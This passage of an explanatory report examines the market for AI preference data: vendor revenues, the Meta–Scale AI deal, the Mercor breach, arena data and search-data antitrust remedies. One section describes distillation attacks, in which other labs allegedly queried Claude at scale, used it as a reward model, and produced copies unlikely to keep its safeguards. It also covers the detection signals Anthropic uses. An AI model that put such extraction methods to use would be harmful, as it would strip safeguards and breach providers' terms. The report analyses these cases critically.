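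Adding these figures would count the same money twice, because a developer's payment to a vendor is also the vendor's revenue. The figures may also measure different things. An industry "worth" $17 billion could have that much in annual sales, or its companies could have that combined value. The second reading is unlikely, since Scale AI alone is valued at $29 billion and Mercor at more than $10 billion.

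Cai's figure is the hardest to believe. If just four labs spent $10 billion each, the total would be $40 billion, nearly six times willdepue's estimate for all vendors. Internal spending could explain part of that gap but probably not most of it. AI Engineer notes that Cai didn't establish what the figure covers. In the talk, he linked it to rooms of people labelling images, which he called the least interesting part of the market.

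Scale AI took in just under $1 billion in 2025, and Bianet and willdepue both put Mercor's revenue at about $2 billion a year, although willdepue calls that a rumour. Together, two of the largest vendors therefore account for about $3 billion, which makes $7 billion for the whole market plausible.

The figures also go out of date within months. In February 2026, Gold reported that Mercor was earning at a rate of more than $500 million a year and paying its experts more than $1 million a day. Bianet's figure of $2 billion came a few months later. Estimates from early 2026 and that summer could differ by billions and both have been right.

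None of these estimates comes with a published calculation, and two of the three people who made them have a reason to be optimistic. Willdepue argues that data companies will be excellent businesses, and Cai ended his talk by announcing work that helps companies sell their data. The totals also include programming tasks, simulated workplaces and expert exams, so they don't show how much developers spend on comparisons of stories or letters.

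### Meta buys 49% of Scale AI

In June 2025, Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, valuing the company at $29 billion, about twice its previous valuation. Scale's co-founder and chief executive, Alexandr Wang, left to run a new Meta unit that aims to build "superintelligence". He took about ten employees with him, according to Forbes' *Inside Scale AI’s Business After Meta’s Bombshell $14 Billion Deal* (2026), and stayed on Scale's board. Meta was trying to catch up with its rivals after the disappointing release of Llama 4.

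Those rivals were Scale's main customers. A vendor that collects on-policy data sees responses from the developer's unreleased models and instructions describing what the developer wants from them. If a company ordered 50,000 comparisons of condolence letters, people at the vendor could guess that its next model was bad at sensitive writing and that the company planned to fix this.

Cai gives a possible example of how data purchases reveal a company's plans. He says that Anthropic bought cybersecurity data in January 2026 and biology data in March and April, and that related products followed two or three months later. AI Engineer cautions that this is Cai's own observation and doesn't establish a causal link, and that Anthropic had announced its life-sciences work earlier.

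Several customers moved away from Scale within days of its deal with Meta. The table draws mainly on Reuters' *Exclusive-Google, Scale AI's largest customer, plans split after Meta deal, sources say* (2025), which relied on unnamed sources.

| Customer | What news reports described in June 2025 |
|---|---|
| Google | Planned to leave Scale, after spending about $150 million in 2024 and planning to spend about $200 million in 2025 |
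| Microsoft | Was backing away |
| xAI | Wanted to leave |
| OpenAI | Had decided to pull back several months earlier, and was phasing out the work by 19 June |

Google's $150 million was about 17% of Scale's $870 million revenue in 2024. Five sources told Reuters that Meta's competitors feared exposing their research priorities and plans.

The deal wasn't the only reason for the departures. Google had been looking for other suppliers for more than a year. OpenAI's position is less clear. *OpenAI plans to continue working with Scale AI* (Nolan, 2025) reported that the company's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said it would keep using Scale as one of several vendors. Three days later, Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI was phasing Scale out. OpenAI denied that it was worried about Meta gaining access to its trade secrets, according to TechRepublic's *Scale AI Lays Off Hundreds After $14.3B Meta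 Investment*. The denial is plausible if OpenAI had started to withdraw months before.

Scale tried to reassure its customers. Lennon and Levinson (2025), in *What Meta’s Investment Means for Our Customers, Partners, and Contributors*, promised that Meta would get no access to Scale's internal systems or its customers' confidential information. They said Scale keeps each customer's data separate, that Wang would not take part in daily operations, and that conflict-of-interest rules would require directors to step aside from some matters. Jason Droege, the interim chief executive, wrote in a letter that Scale was "unequivocally, an independent company" and repeated the commitment to protect customer data. In July he said that Meta, a customer since 2019, had no preferential access to anything (Bloomberg, *Scale AI CEO Stresses Startup’s Independence After Meta Deal*, 2025). A Scale spokesperson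 told CNBC (2025) that Meta's shares carry no votes.

The reports from June 2025 describe customers' fears, not a leak. But customers had no easy way to check whether Scale kept its promises, and even if it did, Wang would still know what he had learned from running the company for about nine years. He was now in charge of building models that would compete with those of his former customers. Switching vendors was relatively easy for Google because data-labelling contracts can be ended quickly, according to two of the sources.

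### Who gained, and what became of Scale

Scale's competitors reported a rush of new business, though they had an interest in making the shift sound big. Handshake's chief executive said that demand had tripled overnight. Labelbox's chief executive expected "hundreds of millions" of dollars in new revenue by the end of the year, and Turing's chief executive said that neutrality was now essential for a vendor. Brendan Foody of Mercor described a large influx of customers from Scale.

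Foody also told Reuters that many labs now want to employ their own raters, which keeps the data inside the lab. Mercor sells technology for recruiting such people, so he would profit from that change too.

About a month after the deal, Scale laid off 14% of its staff because, according to an internal email, demand had changed and the company had expanded its generative AI work too quickly. In November 2025, CNBC found that Scale's website didn't list OpenAI, Google or xAI as customers. Scale's finance chief, Dennis Cinelli, said that the data business had grown every month since the deal. That could be true even if the business was still smaller than before the deal, because the biggest losses probably came at the start.

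Scale's 2025 revenue was just under $1 billion, up by no more than 15% from 2024. That was slow for a market in which Mercor's annual revenue grew from $1 million to more than $500 million in less than two years. Some of Scale's growth may have come from Meta, since the deal extended Meta's contract.

Droege moved investment away from data labelling and towards building AI applications for large companies and governments. In August 2026, Francis deSouza, formerly chief operating officer of Google Cloud, took over as Scale's chief executive. *Scale AI names ex-Google Cloud COO Francis deSouza as CEO* (Dina, 2026) reports that Scale expected applications to overtake data within 18 months. Livemint's *Scale AI layoffs* reports that Scale later cut dozens of jobs in its frontier data team, which serves AI developers. The company said it was still investing in that business.

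*Meta投资的Scale AI聘请前Spotify首席财务官* (Sina Finance, December 2026) lists the accounting firm EY, the Mayo Clinic, Meta and the US Department of Defense among Scale's customers. Meta is the only frontier developer on the list, which may be incomplete. Scale's last confirmed valuation was still the $29 billion set by Meta's purchase.

### The security breach at Mercor

Scale's customers worried about its new owner, but outsiders can also threaten a vendor's customers. In spring 2026, Mercor confirmed that it was one of thousands of companies affected by an attack on LiteLLM, an open-source tool that connects programs to AI models. Mercor's customers included Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, according to Nolan (2026), in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*.

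The hacking group Lapsus$ claimed responsibility and posted samples of what it said was stolen data. Livemint's *Zuckerberg's Meta reportedly pauses work with Mercor* describes the samples as material from Mercor's Slack and ticketing system, and two videos that appeared to show contractors talking to Mercor's AI. Mercor hired outside investigators, but its spokesperson wouldn't say whether anyone had accessed or misused customers' or contractors' data.

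Meta indefinitely paused its work with Mercor after a breach, and a spokesperson confirmed the pause to the Wall Street Journal. OpenAI and Anthropic began their own investigations into the breach, which may have exposed the labs' training methods, according to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026).

There is little evidence about training methods. Mercor confirmed the attack and Meta confirmed the pause, but neither publicly confirmed that anyone, including a competitor, had obtained a lab's instructions or rubrics. The lawsuits mainly concern the contractors. PYMNTS's *AI Startup Mercor Faces Lawsuit Over Data Breach* (2026) reports at least seven lawsuits, and The Next Web reports that one of them affects more than 40,000 people.

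The plaintiffs allege that Mercor shared information from contractors' computers with its clients, used recorded job interviews to train AI models, and trained clients' models on material that other companies may own. Mercor calls the claims speculative and says it complies with the law. If the third claim is true, a developer could have unknowingly trained its models on another company's documents.

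Even counting only what is confirmed, one attack led three competing developers to check whether they had lost anything. Dividing the work among more vendors limits what each one knows. Cai says that labs already use 20 to 30 each, though he thinks they do so because they don't trust any one supplier to keep up quality as it grows. Using more vendors also means that more companies hold material a breach could expose.

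The breach doesn't seem to have hurt Mercor's growth for long. By July 2026 it was discussing a valuation of $20 billion, twice its previous one, according to *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (Dina, 2026). But according to the article's headline, the breach had cost Mercor its business with Meta.

### Open datasets and other people's raters

A developer without ChatGPT's users or Google's budget can start with public data. It can download HelpSteer3 and Arena's published votes within minutes, or gather older collections as Skywork did, though the older collections need careful cleaning. The responses in all of these datasets come from other models, so the developer still lacks judgements of letters written by its own policy.

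A developer with enough money can solve that problem by buying from the vendors that serve the large labs. Reuters reported in 2025 that a single expert annotation could cost as much as $100. At that price, $500,000 buys 5,000 judgements, or about 1,700 pairs with three raters each. The developer gets experienced raters but not the comparisons they made for other clients, and the raters' contracts are meant to stop them from discussing earlier work.

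Developers also look for records of real work. willdepue expects them to license private datasets and even to buy companies for their data. Cai mentions attempts to buy logs from Slack and Jira, which office teams use to talk and to track tasks. Such records can contain preferences that nobody set out to collect. If Tom's manager rewrote his letter before he sent it, the two versions show what the manager thought was better.

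A reader who commented on willdepue's essay doubts that many companies will sell their private data, because they have more reason to keep it as it becomes more valuable. The reader expects most of them to insist that AI developers store none of it.

### Training on another developer's model

*Distillation* means training one model on the outputs or judgements of another. For a subjective task such as letter writing, a developer can collect a stronger model's letters and train its own policy to imitate them. It can also ask the stronger model to grade the policy's drafts and use the grades as the reward. This second method passes on some of what the stronger model learned from its owner's raters and users, even though the owner shares none of their comparisons.

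Distillation is an ordinary technique. Developers use it to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models, and researchers often train on the outputs of other companies' models. For example, Alibaba's Writing-Zero fine-tuned its judge on critiques and scores from Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

OpenAI and Anthropic both have terms that prohibit customers from using their services to develop competing models. A shop may have Claude write letters to its customers, for example, but a company building a rival chatbot may not train it on those letters. Whether a use is allowed depends on what the customer does with the output, which the developer usually can't see.

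On 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of breaking its terms on a large scale. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) lists the number of exchanges with Claude for each company and what Anthropic believes each one wanted.

| Company | Exchanges | What it was after, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading against rubrics, and safe answers to politically sensitive questions |
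| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning and tool use by agents, coding, data analysis, computer use and vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding by agents, and using and coordinating tools |

The rubric claim matters most for subjective tasks. Anthropic says DeepSeek's grading requests "made Claude function as a reward model for reinforcement learning". A rubric grade from Claude would reflect some of Anthropic's judgement about how well a response met each criterion, even if DeepSeek wrote the criteria.

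The number of exchanges limits how much DeepSeek could have done this way. If all 150,000 had been grades of a single response, DeepSeek could have scored about 9,400 prompts once, at 16 responses per prompt. Gunjal and colleagues' medical training set needed more than 320,000 grades for a single pass. But 150,000 grades would be enough to train a separate reward model, which could then score any number of responses. At $20 each, the same number of human judgements would cost $3 million. The true number of grades must be lower, because Anthropic lists other uses for the same exchanges.

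Anthropic says it identified each company with high confidence from technical records, and that other companies confirmed its findings in some cases. It didn't publish the records, so outsiders can't check them. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Says DeepSeek, MiniMax Distilled AI Models for Gains* (2026) reported the accusation the same day Anthropic made it. Anthropic's post includes no reply from the three companies.

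Anthropic also claims that recent progress at these labs depends "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models, but it offers no measurement of this. Testing the claim would require training the same model with and without Claude's outputs. The claim supports Anthropic's case for limiting exports of advanced chips to China, since it implies that Chinese labs haven't caught up through their own innovation. Over 99% of the exchanges came from Moonshot and MiniMax, which Anthropic says mostly sought coding and tool-use capabilities, so the accusation provides little evidence about writing or advice.

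Anthropic also objects on safety grounds, arguing that a model trained on Claude's answers is unlikely to keep Claude's safeguards against misuse, such as seeking help with biological weapons. That is plausible, because a developer that copies Claude's coding skills has no need to copy its refusals. But the argument concerns dangerous capabilities, so it applies much less to a model that has learned to write better letters.

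Anthropic has built systems to detect distillation and is working on ways to make Claude's outputs less useful for it without making them worse for legitimate customers. Distillation is hard to tell apart from legitimate use. Anthropic lists very large numbers of requests, repetitive prompts and a narrow subject as the signs of an attack, but a university group that used Claude to grade 16 drafts of every letter in a rubric experiment would produce the same pattern.

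## Judging whether exclusive preference data gives a lasting advantage

Suppose a developer owns 100,000 judgements of condolence letters, made by people who have lost a parent, and its next model writes better letters than any rival's. How long that lead lasts depends on the answers to four questions.

1. Exclusivity: can rivals get the same data, or hire the people who produced it?
2. Substitutes: can rivals train equally good models on something else, such as a model judge's verdicts?
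3. Returns: does more data keep improving the letters, or would a rival with a tenth as much do nearly as well?
4. Durability: does the data still help when the developer trains its next model?

A lasting advantage needs a good answer to all four questions. If exclusive data goes stale, for example, the developer has the best letters this year but no head start next year. The table applies the questions to three kinds of preference data. Its entries are judgements, because most of the experiments behind them were designed to test something else.

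| | Paid comparisons | Expert rubrics | User feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusivity | Rivals can't see the labels but can hire the raters | Rivals can't see the rubrics but can hire the experts | Strong |
| Substitutes | Good for checkable work, poor for taste | Good where reference answers exist | Few |
| Returns | Continue but shrink | Come mostly from covering new kinds of request | Uncertain, because more votes don't remove bias |
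| Durability | Weak | Good until the policy meets most criteria | Weak for old votes, strong for the supply of new ones |

### Paid comparisons

Contracts keep a developer's comparisons private, but the vendors that collect them also serve its rivals. A rival with $500,000 can get its own collection in about six weeks. The work may even be better, since raters who learned to judge letters for one client keep that skill when they move to the next.

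Model labels replace some of this work. They do worst on matters of taste. Claude 3.5 Sonnet predicted preferences in Chinese writing no better than chance, although newer judges may do better.

The advantage of a bigger budget shrinks as collections grow. Suppose disagreement among raters caps a reward model's accuracy at 84%, the model reaches 70% with 25,000 comparisons, and its distance from the cap halves whenever the data quadruples. It then reaches 77% with 100,000 comparisons and 80.5% with 400,000. At $20 a comparison, a developer that spends $8 million leads a rival that spends $2 million by 3.5 points.

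The halving rule is only an assumption, but in real collections, too, more data sometimes keeps helping and sometimes doesn't. Meta's reward models for Llama 2 were still improving after 1.4 million comparisons. In the LitBench experiments on fiction, a million unbalanced pairs of stories trained a worse reward model than 44,000 carefully balanced ones, so a rival with less data can train a better model if it filters that data well.

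Comparisons are the least durable signal, because judgements of an old model's drafts mostly reward improvements that its successor has already made. They still have some use, since Nvidia was able to train a Llama model with judgements of other models' responses. But developers who want on-policy data have to buy it again for each new model, and a rival can start buying at the same time.

### Expert rubrics

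A rubric stays useful longer than a comparison because it describes a good response instead of ranking two old ones. For example, the criterion "Offers at least one specific kind of help" applies to a letter from any model. Once nearly every letter meets the criterion, it stops being useful and the developer has to pay for harder criteria.

Rivals can replace rubrics more easily than preference data, at least in fields with reference answers. In medicine, Gunjal and colleagues found that model-written rubrics worked about as well as physicians'. A condolence letter has no reference answer, so a bereavement counsellor might supply criteria that no model would generate. But each criterion is only a sentence long, and the counsellor can write much the same one for a rival.

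A rival can get some of the benefit from a fairly small set of rubrics. In the *Autorubric* experiment, about 320 prompts with expert-checked criteria were enough to improve a small model. A large private collection is therefore most valuable for its breadth, since a rubric for letters of condolence does little to improve wedding speeches.

### User feedback

Only OpenAI knows which letters ChatGPT's users copied and which they asked it to rewrite. Public arenas collect votes from different people on different requests, and paid raters have to guess what the user wanted, so rivals have no close substitute for this data.

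Whether more votes keep helping is less clear. In the earlier example of voluntary feedback, 60% of users were satisfied, but 75% of the votes were positive. With 160 votes, the margin of error on the 75% is about seven points. With 1.6 million votes, it is less than a tenth of a point, but the estimate is still 15 points too high.

A large user base helps with rare requests. If one request in a million is for a condolence letter in Welsh, a service with 500 million requests a week receives 500 of them, while a service with two million receives two. A developer can send the 500 to Welsh-speaking raters. This advantage comes from the requests, so it doesn't depend on the quality of users' votes.

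User votes on letters written by a retired model become outdated as quickly as paid comparisons do. A company with hundreds of millions of users can collect new votes within days of releasing a new model, so its lasting advantage is access to those users, for as long as they stay.

### Why private data could make models diverge

In his essay on data collection, willdepue makes the broadest case for an advantage. He argues that data can set a developer apart for long but computing power can't, because any developer with money can buy the same chips. He says frontier models have seemed alike until now because developers trained them on much the same internet data, and he expects them to diverge as each developer trains on more material that only it holds.

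*The Salience of Data*, from the investment newsletter MBI Deep Dives, identifies him as Will DePue, an engineer who had recently left OpenAI. It discusses his essay alongside a 2023 post by another OpenAI engineer, James Betker. Betker, who had trained many generative models, reported that nearly every sufficiently large model, given enough training, converges on the same behaviour if the dataset is the same. If he is right, a model's distinctive behaviour comes from its data, and a rival with equivalent data would get an equivalent model. The developer's advantage would then depend entirely on keeping rivals from obtaining such data.

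DePue cites OpenAI's lead in mathematics and Anthropic's in cybersecurity, which he attributes to focused data collection. He gives no measurements, and a computer can check much of the work in both fields, so neither example shows that private judgements of taste have made one company's letters better than another's. In 2025, Jiang and colleagues found that models from different companies gave very similar answers to open-ended prompts. Those companies already held private preference data, so the data had not yet made their models write very differently.

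He also argues that the last gains are worth the most. A dataset that improves a model by 1% can justify a very high price if the model can then do all of a job instead of 99% of it. For letter writing, that might be data on the few letters that hurt their readers, which general raters would rarely notice.

By his own account, the type of data developers need shifts constantly, which weakens the case for stockpiling. He says the shifts have favoured established vendors, who see early where demand is heading. A vendor with that knowledge can sell it to every buyer, so the advantage may belong to the vendor more than to any developer.

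A reader who commented on the essay proposes an alternative in which models learn on the job from a customer's private data and keep what they learn inside that customer's systems. The customer's model would improve, but the developer would get no data to train the next one.

### When a better product brings in more data

User feedback could produce a loop in which more users supply more data, the data improves the product, and the better product attracts more users. Whether the loop keeps accelerating depends on how strongly each step affects the next.

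Suppose one chatbot leads by 10 percentage points in share of users. Each of those points brings *m* more points in the next round, through better data and then a better product, and each new point does the same in the round after. If *m* is 0.5, the lead grows by 5 points, then 2.5, then 1.25, and the total approaches 10/(1 − *m*), or 20 points. If *m* is 1.2, the lead grows by 12 points, then 14.4, and the chatbot eventually takes nearly the whole market.

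Diminishing returns lower *m* as the collection grows, and so does each new model that makes old votes less useful. Users who notice small quality differences and switch easily raise it. No developer has published an estimate of *m* or of either link in the loop.

A chatbot can also learn about one user without improving for anyone else. If it remembers that Tom works with Ruth and likes plain letters, Tom has a reason to stay. This advantage could last a long time, but it doesn't help attract new customers.

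People describe the loop most often in coding. MBI Deep Dives credits Anthropic's success to an early focus on coding, which gave it programmers' data to improve its models with. The newsletter adds that Anthropic's coding product came into its widest use only in December 2025, less than a year earlier, so rivals may still have time to respond.

SpaceX, whose AI unit develops the Grok models, bought Cursor in 2026, which tests whether a developer can buy its way into the loop. Cursor is a program in which people write code with the help of AI models. Such a program can record which suggestions a programmer keeps, edits or deletes, and each of those actions reflects a judgement of the suggestion. The newsletter MBI Deep Dives relays a social media post that gives an argument for the purchase, which the post's writer heard at ICML, a machine learning conference. The argument is that Cursor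 probably has far more users and coding data than OpenAI's Codex, so Grok could overtake Codex by training on that data. The post gives no figures, and the newsletter doesn't check the claim.

In *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (August 2026), OpenAI said it intended to end Cursor's access to its models and proposed 12 November as the date. While programmers used those models inside Cursor, Cursor's owner could learn how they responded to a rival's output. Whatever OpenAI's reasons, the decision shows that a product company that relies on other developers' models for preference data can lose that source when it becomes a competitor.

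The case is weaker evidence about taste than about coding. Programmers have preferences about readable code, but they often keep a suggestion just because it works.

### How methods and staff reach rivals

A lead can also fade because others learn how the leader got it. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines whether developers with about a tenth of the leaders' computing power can keep up with them. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. Several companies produced reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first, sometimes training them with several times less computing power.

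Researchers also take their knowledge with them when they change employers. Epoch AI points out that staff and ideas move in both directions, so the largest companies gain too. Its examples concern methods, which are easier to take than data. A researcher who leaves OpenAI can explain how to word a rating form or weight thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, but can't legally take the votes. Staff moves therefore weaken an advantage in collecting and using data more than an advantage in owning it.

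Distillation also gives rivals some of the benefit of a developer's private data. Epoch AI guesses that it can make a smaller developer's training several times more efficient, but calls the evidence patchy. By Epoch AI's figures, human voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini, a smaller model it describes as distilled, in only about 56% of comparisons, a lead of about 42 points on an arena's rating scale. This overstates how closely a rival could match the original model, because OpenAI can train its small models with full access to the large ones, while a rival sees only their answers.

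Open-weight models, which anyone can download, have trailed the frontier by a roughly constant amount of time on the Epoch Capabilities Index. If exclusive user data gave a growing advantage, the lag should have widened as the leading chatbots gained users. This is weak evidence about tasks such as letter writing, because the index combines benchmark scores into a measure of general capability, which is a poor guide to whether readers prefer one model's writing. A steady lag could also result from two opposite effects, with private data helping the leaders pull ahead while distillation helps the others keep up.

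Epoch AI concludes that computing power matters most for competing at the frontier, but it doesn't estimate how much of the leading companies' advantage comes from data. Those companies have more users and more computing power than smaller ones, so comparing them can't separate the effects of user data and computing power.

### Unequal shares of the arena's data

The closest thing to a direct test comes from Arena, where many developers collect preference data from the same visitors in unequal amounts. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) audited 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025, using records of about two million votes. Eight of its 13 authors worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the site, as the paper acknowledges.

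A developer that runs its model on its own servers receives every request the site sends to the model, but it doesn't automatically receive the votes. The site's policy let developers ask for 20% of the data, including votes, from contests involving their own models. Singh and colleagues estimated each developer's share of the requests from the number of contests its models had appeared in.

| Recipient | Estimated share of requests |
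|---|---|
| OpenAI | 20.4% |
| Google | 19.2% |
| OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic together | 62.8% |
| 83 open-weight models | 29.7% |
| 41 fully open-source models | 8.9% |

Some of these groups overlap, since Meta's Llama models are open-weight. The four large companies' share was 68 times the combined share of Allen AI, Stanford, Princeton and Berkeley.

Developers could collect a larger share of requests by entering more models. Cohere's share rose from 5.9% to 19.4% when it ran three unreleased variants instead of one. Meta had 27 unreleased variants on the site before it launched Llama 4, while one outside observer had suspected seven. The site also showed some models much more often than others. The highest daily figure for a single model from OpenAI or Google was about 34% of the contests that the researchers sampled, compared with 3.4% for Allen AI. Each daily figure rests on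 only 100 to 200 contests, so the exact percentages are unreliable, but a tenfold gap is too large to be chance.

Model retirement widened the gap. The site's code listed 47 models as retired, but 205 of the 243 models had almost stopped appearing, including about 88% of the open models and 80% of the proprietary ones.

These shares are less valuable than they sound. Arena had collected about three million votes, each comparing responses from two models, so OpenAI's 20.4% comes to about 1.2 million requests. A fifth of those requests would yield at most 245,000 votes. Buying that many comparisons at $20 each would cost about $4.9 million, a fortieth of what Google planned to spend with Scale AI in 2025. Every frontier developer could afford that, though a university could not.

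### What training on arena data achieved

Singh and colleagues then tested whether the data helps. They fine-tuned three copies of a Cohere model with 7 billion parameters, each on about 166,000 examples (1,300 steps of 128). The copies differed only in the share of examples that came from arena contests. The rest came from Cohere's own collection of instructions, maths, code and multilingual tasks.

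They tested each copy on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult requests taken from the arena, and GPT-4o judged the copy's answers against those of Llama 3.1 8B. They also tested each copy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

| Training examples from the arena | Win rate on Arena-Hard | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

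The copy with the most arena data won 112% more often than the copy with none. The first 30% of arena data added 19 points to the win rate, but the next 40% added only seven. General knowledge didn't improve, which supports the researchers' view that the gains were specific to the arena.

The experiment measures the value of arena data as a whole, so it can't show how much the exclusive preference votes added. Fine-tuning teaches a model to imitate responses, and the gain includes whatever the copies learned from the requests and responses in the contests. The researchers trained each copy once and didn't search for the best settings. They regard their figures as a lower bound because large developers may hold five to ten times more arena data. But returns shrank quickly, which suggests that the extra data would add less than its size implies.

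Part of the gain may come from training on near-copies of the test requests. Of the requests Cohere's models received in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January 2025. Arena-Hard's requests came from the same site, although the researchers didn't report how many also appeared in the training data.

Older data loses some of this value as the visitors change. Russian requests rose from 1% of the total in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024, while Chinese requests rose to 16.4% in March 2024 and then fell to 6.2% by January 2025. A developer that trained on the 2023 requests would have prepared for a largely English-speaking audience. A steady supply of recent requests is therefore more useful than a large archive of old ones.

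### The arena operators' reply

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* rejects several of the findings. It objects that the 112% gain shows nothing about the arena itself, because it was measured on 500 fixed requests with a model as judge and no human votes. The objection is partly right. Singh and colleagues cite a 98.6% correlation between Arena-Hard results and the arena's human rankings, but a correlation across models in general may not hold for a model trained on requests similar to Arena-Hard's. They did, however, describe the 112% as a gain on Arena-Hard.

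LMArena also says that open models made up 40.9% of the contests, against the 8.8% it attributes to the paper. The figures differ mostly because the lower one leaves out open-weight models such as Llama. The paper's two categories of open models add up to 38.6%, close to LMArena's figure.

On unequal testing, LMArena says its policy has been public since March 2024 and any developer may enter as many variants as the site can handle. Large companies enter more because they build more. LMArena also says it shows the best models more often to give visitors a better experience. These reasons explain the imbalance but don't reduce it. A small laboratory gains little from permission to enter 27 variants if it can train only one.

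The two sides also disagree about how much a developer gains by testing many variants and publishing the best score. Singh and colleagues simulated a gain of about 50 points from 20 variants. LMArena replied that the simulation used an arbitrary spread of quality among the variants. It estimated a gain of about 11 points with 50 variants and 3,000 votes, and said this gain fades as new votes arrive.

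The estimates differ because LMArena's assumes the gain is luck, which more votes remove, while the simulation assumes that some variants really are better. If they are, choosing the best one is a legitimate use of human preferences, and the developer keeps the gain. Only developers with many variants can get this advantage, even if they never train on the votes.

LMArena promised to state explicitly that every developer may test several variants, and to mark retired models clearly. If a developer tests more than 10 variants at once, the site will label the released model's score provisional until the model receives 2,000 new votes.

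### The experiment that is missing

No one has published a measurement of how much exclusive preference data adds to a frontier developer's model. The arena experiment used one small model and data that many developers can get. Comparing companies doesn't isolate the effect either, because they also differ in computing power, staff and pretraining.

A developer with a popular chatbot could test this by training four copies of one policy with the same computing budget. The first would use only public data and model labels. The second would add comparisons that any rival could buy, the third would also add a tenth of the developer's private feedback, and the fourth would add all of it. Readers from the intended audience would judge the outputs. The gap between the second and fourth copies would show how much the private feedback adds to what rivals could buy, and the gap between the third and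 fourth would show whether more of it keeps helping. Repeating the test on the next model with the old feedback would show how well the advantage lasts.

The developer has little reason to publish the answer, because a large effect would attract regulators and a small one would disappoint investors who believe in the loop.

### Search data as a comparison

Courts and regulators have already had to decide what to do about exclusive user data in web search. A search engine learns from what people type, how it ranks the results and which results they click. A click on the third result instead of the first is a kind of comparison between the two, and Google has collected far more of these comparisons than anyone else.

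In August 2024, US District Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally monopolised search. Google was paying Apple, Samsung and others more than $20 billion a year to be the default search engine. Mehta later refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser. He instead required it to give some rivals a one-time snapshot of its search data to help them build search engines or AI products, according to Business Standard's *Judge denies Google bid to pause search data-sharing order in monopoly case*.

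Sharma (2026), in *Search Remedies in Google Antitrust Case Can Work*, writes that the order covers Google's index of web pages and its data on queries, rankings and users' interactions with results. Rivals can also license Google's search results, for at most 40% of their queries in the first year and a declining share after that. Sharma argues that the data has to be recent and the price close to cost. Even then, he says, the data supplies only a small part of what a competitive search engine needs, so rivals would still have to invest heavily.

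In late 2026, rivals were still waiting for Google to start sharing. Mehta had refused to pause the order during Google's appeal because any sharing was months away, and he required 45 days' notice before it starts. At a hearing on 30 October, he said he was concerned about the slow preparations (Koenig (2026), *Google Search Judge 'Increasingly Concerned' By Fix Delays*). In November, the committee that oversees the order told him that generative AI companies could receive Google's search results while the system blocked "grounding", which means basing a model's answers on retrieved pages (Koenig (2026), *DOJ Experts Back AI Cos. Getting Syndicated Google Results*). The appeals court has scheduled arguments for January (Perlman (2026), *DC Circ. Tees Up Google, Meta Cases For January Arguments*).

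The European Union has gone further on data freshness. In July 2026, the European Commission ordered Google to share anonymised search data with eligible competitors, including AI chatbots that offer search, from January 2027. Competitors will get daily records for five years at cost-based prices (Rijo, 2026, *Google loses fight to strip 90%+ of unique queries*). Google had wanted to remove more than 90% of unique queries, which would have taken out many of the rare requests that a small search engine sees least often. The Commission reasoned that competitors need the data to improve their services, and that Google's advantage comes from many years of collecting it at scale (Pala, 2026, *EU orders Google to open Android AI features, share search data*). Google can still assess whether sharing with a particular company poses serious security or privacy risks, and the courts can still review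 the decisions, according to Cyprus Mail's *European Commission imposes new binding rules on Google* (2026).

Each new model makes old preference votes less useful, so rivals would need a daily feed of the data. A single snapshot would give them only one chance to catch up.

The comparison with search only partly supports the case about chatbots. Both authorities treated accumulated user data as an advantage that rivals can't easily match, but neither order covers thumbs votes or comparisons of AI responses. Clicks are also easier to reuse. Search engines rank largely the same web pages, so a click on a page about grief helps Google's rivals judge a page they can show too. A thumbs-up on ChatGPT's letter to Ruth describes a letter that a rival's model would not have written. To learn much from it, the rival would need Tom's request and the whole response, which are much harder to anonymise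 than a search for "condolence letter examples".
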